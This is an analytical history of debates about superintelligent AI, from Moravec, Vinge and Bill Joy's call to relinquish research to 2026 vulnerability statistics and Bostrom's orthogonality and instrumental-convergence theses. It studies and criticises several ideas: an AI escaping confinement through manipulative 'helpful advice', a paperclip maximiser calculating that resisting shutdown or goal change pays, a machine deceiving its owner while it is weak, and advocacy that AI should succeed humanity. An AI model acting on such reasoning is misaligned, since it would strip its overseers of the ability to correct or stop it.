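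Fast enough hardware did not bring human-level intelligence. The Foresight Institute rated IBM's $30 million Blue Gene supercomputer above 100 trillion operations a second before 2008, and nothing like a human mind ran on it. Moravec's answer was that nobody would tie up such an expensive machine to imitate one person when people are so cheap. He also foresaw that large computers would do the training and pass what they learned to many smaller machines. Companies train today's AI models this way, though the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips, a far greater advantage than the thousandfold one he had in mind. He was closer to the truth than McCarthy, but the field lacked more than computing power.

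### The robot that did not come

Moravec's forecasts about robots were much worse. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he wrote in 1998 that the near-term predictions in *Mind Children* had held up well apart from "one big exception", the continued lack of mobile robots to help around the house. "But, this time for sure!" he added, and promised small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and "universal" robots, able to do almost any simple chore, by 2010.

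Robot vacuum cleaners arrived on schedule, but in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) Moravec described the popular Roomba as a simple beast that moved at random and got stuck in clutter. Only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide, and his own company, Seegrid, had just sold its first dozen. Customers wanted robots that ran for six months without trouble, and they returned ones that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. Moravec still hoped for universal robots by 2010, but they did not arrive by then.

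Moravec thought seeing and moving were harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, whereas people have reasoned abstractly for perhaps 100,000 years and do it badly. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

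Machines have mostly matched human abilities in the order Moravec predicted, since AI systems proved important theorems before robots could reliably do housework. He was wrong about social interaction, which he expected to come late. He thought full intelligence would come soonest from robots that gained the abilities of lizards, then mice, then monkeys, before they could reason like people. Language models instead learned to hold a conversation from text, without a body.

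### Leaving the body

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argued that medicine could never free people from biology. The average lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but hardly anyone lived past 115. Natural selection does little to prolong adults' lives once their young can manage alone. The body also has no plan of itself to guide repairs of the small errors that build up in its cells. Surgeons can replace a worn-out heart, which is only a pump, but they cannot replace a person's brain without losing the knowledge that makes that person who they are.

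Minsky thought the brain was too small in any case. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments in which nobody learned and later remembered more than about 2 bits a second over any long period. At that rate, a person who learned for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. This is a narrow measure of knowledge, since the experiments tested memory for things like words, pictures and snatches of music. Minsky saw no reason why painting or skiing should be different, but he had no measurements of them.

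Minsky's solution was to attach devices to the brain and then replace it part by part. Each part of the brain ignores most of the detail in the parts it depends on, so he thought a copy of a part would need only to have the same important effects on its neighbours. By the end we would have made ourselves into machines, so he saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us", and preferred Moravec's name for them, "mind children".

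Moravec imagined a quicker route, now called mind uploading, in which a person's mind is moved from the brain to a computer. In Platt's account, a robot surgeon peels away a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and simulates every neuron it removes, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a machine. Moravec had made the underlying argument at school, when he asked at what point you would stop being human if somebody replaced your neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job.

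The point is hard to name, but this proves less than it seems to, because many small losses can add up to a large one. Scanning a brain without destroying it would also cause trouble, because there would then be two of you and the original would still be mortal. Moravec half admitted this in 1994, when he suggested that voters might let one copy of an emigrant stay on Earth, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". The modification would hardly be necessary if having a copy go into space were as good as going yourself.

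If uploading preserves the person, it offers more freedom, in the sense of capability, than Wilde imagined. Minsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience half a minute as a year. If uploading does not preserve the person, the patient dies and only a close copy remains.

Minsky asked several audiences what they thought of living for centuries, and at least three quarters seemed to feel that life was already long enough. This worried him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. He might have asked what they would lose by refusing. An option to live for 500 years makes people freer in Sen's sense even if they refuse it, as long as they can then carry on as before. But people who refused would probably lose their jobs and most of their influence in a world with minds a million times faster.

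### Vinge's doubts

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, made much the same forecast in 1993 and was frightened by it. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity because our present ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. Vinge adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but thought Good had ignored its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

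Vinge did not think anyone could prevent this, because automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a country that banned it would only ensure that another got there first. He did not trust confinement either. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have more than 2,700 years of thinking in each of their days, and could use that time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also rejected built-in laws, on which the comfortable retirement Moravec imagined for humans depended. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, so competition would favour machines with looser rules.

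Vinge feared extinction less than the possibility that a superhuman mind might keep minds of about human ability as useful components, each so dedicated to one task that we would think it insane. A year later, Moravec proposed building robots that enjoyed their bondage. Vinge had already seen that something similar might happen to us, or to whatever was left that resembled us.

He therefore looked for a way for people to take part, which he called intelligence amplification. Computers and networks would make people themselves more intelligent, and he thought this might be much easier than building a mind from scratch. He suggested entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, designing decision software that users could guide as well as consult, and connecting electronics to nerves.

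Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not. One reader told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that people inherit a deadly competitiveness from evolution, so a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than an amplified human one.

Chess later exposed another difficulty with amplification. In the 2000s, teams of people and programs could beat the best programs playing alone. The programs kept improving while the people did not, so a human partner now adds little or nothing. Amplification keeps people in charge only while they have something to contribute, and to keep contributing they would have to change as fast as their machines. Vinge had already considered such change in a mind that lived for thousands of years. It would have to keep growing or else repeat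 itself, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have for the person it had once been.

### Are they our children?

Platt reports that Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific". Moravec denied that he was describing humanity's demise, and told Platt that robots would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct.

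Moravec's comparison of machines to children leaves out that children usually inherit the world because their parents grow old and die, and do not usually need the matter in their parents' bodies. His machines would displace people who could otherwise have gone on living and having ordinary children. Parents are glad when their children do well because they love them, and perhaps because they hope for some help in old age. Building a machine does not by itself give people either reason to be glad of its success. Most people would also have had no say in making these machines, which a small number of engineers would build on behalf of everyone else.

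Moravec expected machines to share human values because they would develop from our programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes him as saying that they would "share our goals and values". But a child's DNA builds a human brain, and most children come to feel pity and affection without their parents designing those feelings, whereas a machine starts with whatever its makers manage to put in. In Moravec's own story, the built-in laws matter less and less once companies in space begin to alter themselves, and the variants that spread best take over.

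Moravec's best answer was that machines that live for ever and remember billions of others would benefit from a reputation for honesty, because nobody would deal with a known cheat. This is a good reason for them to be honest with one another, but it would not protect people, who would have almost nothing to trade. Moravec also expected the machines to take an interest in us, as we do in the origins of life, and to re-create our whole civilisation in simulation. Such interest would not guarantee that they treated us well, since people are interested in mice and keep millions of them in laboratories.

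Moravec also did not consistently treat the machines as his children, since he would have kept the tame ones in bondage for life.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, argues more strongly for relaxing about values. We already accept that our biological descendants may not share our values, the commenter says, so we have no reason to be pickier about digital ones. Our great-grandparents would have disliked much of what we believe, and few of us think they should have been able to prevent it. A reply in the same thread is that human cultures vary only within the range of what a human mind can hold, while digital minds could vary far more. That seems right, and it means that centuries of tolerable change among people are poor evidence about machine values, though it doesn't show that those values would be bad.

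### Enhanced, kept or replaced

Moravec was optimistic about three possible outcomes, in which people might be enhanced, kept in comfort, or replaced. He moved between these as if each led naturally to the next, but his optimism is easier to judge one outcome at a time.

Enhancement adds most to freedom as capability, provided the enhanced person is still the same person. Whether it protects anyone from domination depends on who can afford it and who controls the equipment. An uploaded mind that runs on a company's computer exists only as long as the company allows. People who decline enhancement would be in an even worse position if the enhanced became as powerful as Vinge's reader feared.

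Under Moravec's scheme, people would live in comfort and have almost anything they could ask for. In principle, the scheme would also protect them from domination, since they would make the laws and the machines would obey. But he expected that control to fail in time, leaving people dependent on the machines' good will. He mused that we might end up as pets or as animals in a nature preserve, which is close to what Butler had predicted in 1863. Even before control failed, people on Earth would face considerable interference, because becoming too powerful would be grounds for exile.

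If machines replaced people, nobody would be left to have any of the three freedoms. The machines might have all three, but that would be worth something only if they were conscious. Moravec avoided this question by asking how anyone could prove that a machine which claims to be conscious is not. The lack of such proof may be a good reason to treat the machine kindly, but it seems a weak reason to let machines replace people.

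Moravec also said that nobody would be forced to buy robots. People would buy a cleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that seemed to love them, and could refuse each time. But someone who refuses can still lose their job to a neighbour's robots, and machines in space might still want the Earth. When Platt asked about people who disliked this kind of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

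He also argued that sooner or later an asteroid or an unstable sun would cause a disaster that humans could not survive. This is a reason to have powerful machines, and perhaps to settle other planets, but not to accept being replaced by machines, since machines able to outlive such a disaster might also be able to save people from it.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The view that AI should succeed humanity still has defenders. In 2025 the author David A. Price called them "cheerful apocalyptics" in the *Wall Street Journal*. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* identifies Richard Sutton as a distinguished advocate. Sutton works at the University of Alberta and received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in March 2025. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price also writes that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued that digital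 life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. In Price's summary, Page wanted to "let the best minds win". Price calls this a niche position in AI but says it has influential believers.

"Best" here could mean best at getting resources, or best by some other standard, such as wisdom or happiness. A contest for resources shows only which minds are best at getting them. Rats have done very well in such contests on many islands, and nobody concludes that the birds they ate deserved it. To approve of the winners, Page would need another standard, and then it would make sense to check whether the machines met it before releasing them.

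Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that excessive fear has already done the world great harm by holding back technologies such as nuclear energy, and that we must free our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become". He is promising machines freedom from interference, whereas writers from Wilde to the committee of 1964 had hoped that machines would free people.

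Some critics object to the hope of escaping the body. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces the hope that technology will "emancipate" the mind from the body to Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and cites the scholar Robert Geraci, who compares such hopes to religious prophecy. Moravec himself told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians. This resemblance doesn't make the belief false, but it is a reason to suspect that people hold it because they are afraid to die.

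That fear may explain a story in Spinney's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026). According to one guest's paraphrase, the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told a roomful of AI researchers that they were lucky to belong to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The host said they could upload their minds instead, though nobody has yet done this.

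## 2000 and 2001: Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Moravec's forecasts in the late 1990s and began to wonder whether people should stop some kinds of research. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he had helped create the Java programming language and much of the software that ran the early internet. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his worry to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and become nearly immortal. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book.

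The book quoted a passage about a world in which machines do everything better than people. In one version, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anybody else. A kind elite might feed everyone, find them wholesome hobbies and give "treatment" to anyone dissatisfied. These people might be happy but would "most certainly not be free".

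Joy then turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. It describes the slave with a kind master, where the master is either the machines or the people who own them.

### Why Joy wanted to stop

Joy was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. He thought all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but if a device and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, there would be almost 17 million of them after a day, given enough material and energy. Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous, had warned that tough artificial bacteria might reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Nanotechnologists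 called this the "gray goo" problem.

Joy also thought that using these technologies would require knowledge more than rare materials. A country that wants nuclear weapons has to get uranium or plutonium and build large plants, which others may notice. He expected small groups, or even individuals, to be able to engineer a plague without rare materials or large plants, and called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

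Joy's worry about robots was that they might outcompete people. He quoted Moravec's comparison with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Competing robot industries might push up the price of energy and land until people could not afford to live. This could happen without terrorism or an accident, even if everyone involved obeyed the law. Joy proposed the same remedy for both dangers, but inspections that catch a secret germ laboratory would not keep land affordable.

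Joy overstated what knowledge can do by itself. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 it harmed nobody, partly because it had grown a strain used in vaccines. But Joy was right about the direction of change. In 2002 researchers in New York State used the published genetic sequence of poliovirus and mail-order DNA to build the live virus. Nanotechnology has advanced much more slowly. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely by 2020, but it still hasn't happened.

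Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy feared that it might attack living things, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant restricting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

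Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would have been creating threats to itself. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. Joy called this a "shining example", but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. The American decision may still have been right, but it did not persuade the country's main rival to do the same.

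### Kurzweil's narrower limits

Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the dangers were real and said he often had to defend Joy against people who thought them impossible. He objected to Joy's remedy because the benefits and the dangers come from the same tools. A laboratory that can redesign a virus to treat cancer may also be able to make a deadlier one. In support, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's argument that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the rest, because medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. Kaczynski had concluded that people should give it all up, but Kurzweil thought few would want to return to the short and precarious lives of two centuries ago.

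He did not think a ban could separate nanotechnology from other engineering, either. Engineers in every industry were making things smaller, in many projects with different aims. If governments banned the whole field, responsible researchers would stop and others would continue underground. Terrorists might then be the only people with the expertise, and nobody else would know how to defend against them.

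Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposal by Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should never build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another rule would require replicators to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central computer instead of carrying them, so that copying could be blocked. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defences designed for each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

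Kurzweil's argument about bans also applies to his own rules, since a terrorist would ignore a narrow ban too. But a narrow ban interferes very little with an honest laboratory's work, so fewer people have a reason to break it, and inspectors know what to look for.

Joy and Kurzweil may have disagreed less than they seemed to. Joy wrote of giving up "certain" technologies and thought that genetically engineered rice with added vitamin A was probably good. Kurzweil said they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. But Joy never listed what he would forbid, which makes his proposal hard to judge, because a ban on publishing the genetic sequences of deadly viruses is very different from a ban on nanotechnology.

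### What computer viruses show

Kurzweil cited computer viruses, which copy themselves and had not existed a few decades earlier, as evidence that defences work. He estimated that antivirus software and similar defences had kept the damage to much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers, although people had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected.

Kurzweil thought the obvious objection, that computer viruses do not kill people, made his case stronger. Because viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to release them and everyone else is fairly relaxed about stopping them. He expected the response to a deadly replicator to be "vastly more intense".

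However, antivirus companies learned from their failures. When a new virus infected some machines, engineers studied it and sent a defence to all the others. The owners of the infected machines could restore their files. This method only works if people survive the first failure, so it could not protect them from a replicator that destroys the world it spreads through.

A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a replicator had a one in a thousand chance each year of killing everyone, a century would still pass safely about 90% of the time, and the average damage would look small throughout.

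The covid pandemic was a partial test of Kurzweil's prediction. The response was intense, and scientists designed vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. But testing and manufacture took most of 2020, and the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Humanity was never close to extinction, and it will probably respond faster next time. Still, an engineered virus that spread as quickly and killed a far larger share of the people it infected could do most of its harm before any vaccine arrived.

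### More and the extropians

The philosopher Max More answered Joy for the extropians, a movement that had grown from a magazine founded in 1988 and wanted to overcome human limits through technology. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000) quotes the movement's principles, which included an indefinite lifespan and the removal of "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" to what people can make of themselves. The extropians therefore wanted to remove both political limits, which are mostly interference, and biological limits, which restrict capability.

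In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More argued that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised cures, wealth and military power. The world had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only the responsible countries gave up the research, they would leave themselves unarmed against the others. More therefore wanted open societies to go faster, so that they would have the best defences.

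He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God requires little and might avoid an infinite loss. Relinquishment looks like an equally easy choice only if it sacrifices little and is likely to work. In a hypothetical example, the new technologies carry a 30% risk of extinction, which a ban would cut to 5% if everybody obeyed it but raise to 40% if only the responsible did. The ban would then make people safer only if the chance of universal obedience were above about 29%. More put that chance at practically zero, and Joy gave no figure.

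Max More also argued that giving up the research could itself lead to deaths. People were already dying one by one of disease and old age, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity", and the research Joy wanted to stop might save them. Over 50 million people died in 2000, nearly 1% of everybody alive. Counting only people then alive, ending all death a year earlier would save almost as many lives as lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. But nobody expected the research to end all death at once, and extinction would also prevent future generations from being born.

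More went further and said that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the right choice for someone who valued knowledge and progress. He could reasonably say this about risks to himself. But he also said that six billion people had not agreed to Joy's plan, and his own position would put those same people at risk without their agreement.

### Forecasts that leave people out

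John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that the optimists and the pessimists were making the same mistake. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, complained that futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. They recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Protests, regulation, accidents and treaties then greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. As late as 1974, experts had predicted 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, put the actual number at around 100.

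Brown and Duguid thought a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. Thomas Malthus, the economist who expected population to outrun the food supply, calculated in effect that there would be 256 times as many people by 2000, but there were about six times as many. They thought Malthus and Joy had given useful warnings without thinking enough about how people would respond.

Brown and Duguid also pointed out that nothing replicates without a suitable environment. A seaweed that has spread across the Mediterranean, for example, needs the right water and an absence of predators. Artificial replicators would at first be far more delicate, so people could control them by controlling their environment. This is a good answer to gray goo but a weaker one to an engineered plague, because a plague's environment is the human body. For that threat, they saw more hope in people's ability to organise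 against it.

Brown and Duguid's forecasts about machines have not held up well. They thought robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They joked that they would worry about robots when robots could enter a debate, survive a committee meeting or pass a law. Language models can now debate well. Brown and Duguid were right that technologists skip over difficult steps, but they did not foresee which steps would stay difficult.

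Michael Dertouzos of MIT drew a more definite conclusion from bad forecasts in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, his 2001 exchange with Kurzweil. He said that since people cannot judge where a technology is going, they should not give one up on the strength of reason alone. But uncertainty about a technology does not make it safe. Dertouzos also argued that the proportion of harmful uses matches the proportion of bad people, which stays roughly constant. Even if he was right, that would not answer Joy, because the danger depends on how much harm each bad person can do. If one person in a million wanted to kill everybody, the world of 2000 had about 6,000 such people.

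### Whether a ban could work, and what it would cost

The history of nuclear power weakens More's claim that relinquishment is impossible. Several democracies slowed or abandoned nuclear power, at considerable cost, without becoming tyrannies. But nuclear plants are large and easy to find, and neighbours object to them. A ban on work that people can do in a small laboratory is much harder to enforce. Joy hoped to build on the inspections that diplomats were then negotiating for the biological weapons treaty, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the negotiations collapsed.

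AI is easier to monitor than Joy expected in one respect. He wrote that the new technologies would not need large facilities, but companies train the most capable AI models in huge data centres. This is one reason the 2026 proposals to slow or halt AI are more practical than his was. Once a company has trained a model, though, anyone who gets hold of the file can copy it.

Joy admitted that enforcement would mean a "loss of privacy and freedom of action", because inspectors would have to check companies' computers as well as their laboratories. More said that in practice enforcement would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. Brown and Duguid added that people who overestimate a threat may come to see civil liberties as a luxury. They noted that Malthus's false alarm had helped justify harsh treatment of the English poor.

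Kurzweil's alternative also had this problem, since it relied on surveillance too. How much surveillance a rule requires depends largely on how narrow the rule is. A company that sells DNA can check its orders for the sequences of dangerous viruses without learning much about its other customers. Officials would have to look almost everywhere to enforce a ban on a whole field.

All of this concerns interference. On Pettit's account, a ban can interfere with people without dominating them if the inspectors answer to the people they inspect. Secret inspectors with wide powers would dominate even people who never broke a rule. Leaving everybody alone would not prevent domination either, because someone who could start a plague at will would dominate millions.

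### Attack and defence in 2026

Joy doubted that defence could keep up with attack, while Kurzweil and More thought it could if good people had the best tools. Software security now provides a test of these views. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner did not intend. Whoever finds one can fix it or exploit it, and AI has made finding them much easier for everyone.

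In June 2026 forecasters expected about 66,000 newly catalogued flaws for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). By 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, though some of it comes from cataloguers adding old records.

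Attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that has been steady. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that the share was similar in the first half of the year for flaws people found with AI (14 of 1,061). The VulnCheck researcher who counted them concluded that, for now, AI was more likely to help defenders.

But if the share is constant and the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. VulnCheck had added nearly 500 entries to its list of exploited flaws by the end of June. By mid-November the figure was 1,363, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), so the monthly rate had more than doubled since the summer, unless VulnCheck changed how it counts. The American government's list had shown no rise by July. Both lists include only attacks that somebody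 noticed. Attackers are also getting faster, as the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026.

The share of flaws that people fix is harder to establish. In April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also searched open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and had 37,966 findings by 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the result a "staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked this figure against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 findings that maintainers have released a fix for, whether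 or not they replied to the report.

| Counted as fixed | Out of | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 4% |
| 629 with a repair released | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12% |

The last row is the fairest measure of what maintainers have done, because they cannot fix flaws nobody has reported to them. Even so, nearly nine in ten of the reported flaws had not been repaired. Some reports need no repair. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no security flaw. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. Anthropic calls the number of repairs a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed findings, but a slower one.

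These figures leave out most of the defenders' work. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but the public ledger does not show how many they have fixed. Google's updates show more clearly what a rich company can do. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one July update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in a similar update a year before. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself.

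So far, Kurzweil's optimism about software has held up best where a program's owner has the staff to fix it and can send the fix to every user. Elsewhere, finding a flaw may help attackers more than defenders. Clubic describes a supermarket refrigerator controller whose manufacturer stopped issuing fixes in March. After VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, somebody tried to exploit one within 1 hour and 40 minutes.

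Defenders cannot rely on keeping such discoveries secret, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. For this reason Google's Project Zero, which hunts for flaws, will cut the time it gives companies to fix a flaw before publishing it from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic is moving to 30 days for serious flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that overworked maintainers will "burn out and give up". A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it, and drugs and vaccines, the nearest equivalent of a repair for an engineered plague, usually take far longer than 30 days.

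## 2001 to 2019: the good outcome is made to depend on the machine's goals

Joy and his critics argued about whether people could stop dangerous research, and spent less time on what would make an intelligent machine dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI theorist who later studied the growth rates in Good's intelligence explosion, worked on that question in the same years and reversed his answer.

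### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the arrival of superintelligence. He did not worry about what goals such a machine would have, because he thought a mind far cleverer than ours would work out what was right and do it.

In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, he traces this belief to his childhood. Adults used to tell him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person. He took this for denial, since he had used his own intelligence to build his code of ethics. He also pointed out that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. In this puzzle, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than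 if both do. He concluded that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

The chimpanzee example shows that some moral insights require intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence is enough to make someone behave morally. A swindler can understand the Prisoner's Dilemma and use that understanding to find people who will stay loyal while he betrays them.

Yudkowsky gave up his belief slowly, between about 2000 and 2003 according to Yudkowsky and Ruby's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. The summaries of his essays in *Rationality Reading Group*, a discussion series, suggest why it took so long. He was good at refuting other people, and inferred that his own ideas must be right. He also treated morality as mysterious, which he later thought was his big mistake. After noticing a small inconsistency in his position, he began to consider "Friendly AI", a machine designed from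 the start to be good for people, as a contingency plan. This let him examine his main view without first abandoning it.

If a machine will not discover the right goals by itself, its builders have to supply them. Hurrying then seems like a bad idea, because it leaves less time to find out how. But in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. He preferred a well-paid research project on an island, where people could work on the problem without publishing their results, though he thought this had roughly no chance of happening.

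### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the general point the orthogonality thesis in 2012. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom was comparing intelligence and final goals to the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal (at right angles), because you can move along either axis without moving along the other. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else.

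"Intelligence" is used narrowly here to mean skill at working out which actions will bring about a goal, and it does not include wisdom or decency. David Hume had made a similar claim about reason and morality in 1739. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal.

Bostrom's Oxford colleague Armstrong defended a narrower version in three steps in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first argued that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. One example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but the reward is a separate part of the formula, so a mathematician can write in any reward. Armstrong then argued that if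 people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they can build it with any goal, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or with the help of other machines.

The step from AIXI to real engineering is the hardest to accept. Engineers train a modern AI system on examples and see what it does, rather than writing in a goal as a mathematician writes a reward into a formula. They may be unable to produce the goal they had in mind even if a machine with that goal is possible.

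Another objection is that there may be moral facts, and that anyone who understands them will want to act on them. If so, a superintelligence would see that its goal was pointless or cruel and drop it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog by the philosopher John Danaher, explains that Bostrom answers such criticisms by appealing to the possibility of a final goal that is stable and overwhelming. An agent with such a goal would judge everything by it, including any proposal to change it. Danaher emphasises that Bostrom only needs such a goal to be possible.

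The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals an intelligent machine could have, and it gives no reason to expect bad ones. If it is true, however, the young Yudkowsky was wrong to be sure that a cleverer machine must be a better one. The thesis bears on the last of the four premises of the optimistic case, that the machines do what people want. Optimists had often assumed that this would come with intelligence, but if Bostrom is right, somebody has to secure it separately.

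### Paperclips

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, gives the reason to expect trouble. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. He listed staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and getting better technology and more resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar list in 2008. A post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) describes these as "good tricks" of reasoning about means and ends, and says they are not benign.

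Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then as much of space as it can reach, into paperclips and paperclip factories. It destroys people without any hostility toward them, because it can use their atoms and because they might switch it off.

For example, suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips produces 1,000 a day and would last ten years, but its owner intends to switch it off tomorrow. If it lets him, it will make 1,000 more. If it tries to stop him and has a 1% chance of success, it will make more than 36,000 on average. It would also resist if he tried to change its goal to staples, because it would then make very few paperclips.

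Wiener had also warned about badly specified goals, but in his example of a bottle factory, an attentive owner could have stopped the line. The paperclip machine has a reason to deceive an attentive owner, because he is an obstacle to its goal.

The calculation assumes that the goal has no upper limit and that the machine loses nothing if an attempt fails. A machine that would lose its factory if its owner caught it plotting does better to behave, at least while it is weak. A machine built to make 1,000 paperclips and then stop seems to have no reason to resist, though Bostrom thought it might go on gathering resources to check its count, because it could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly.

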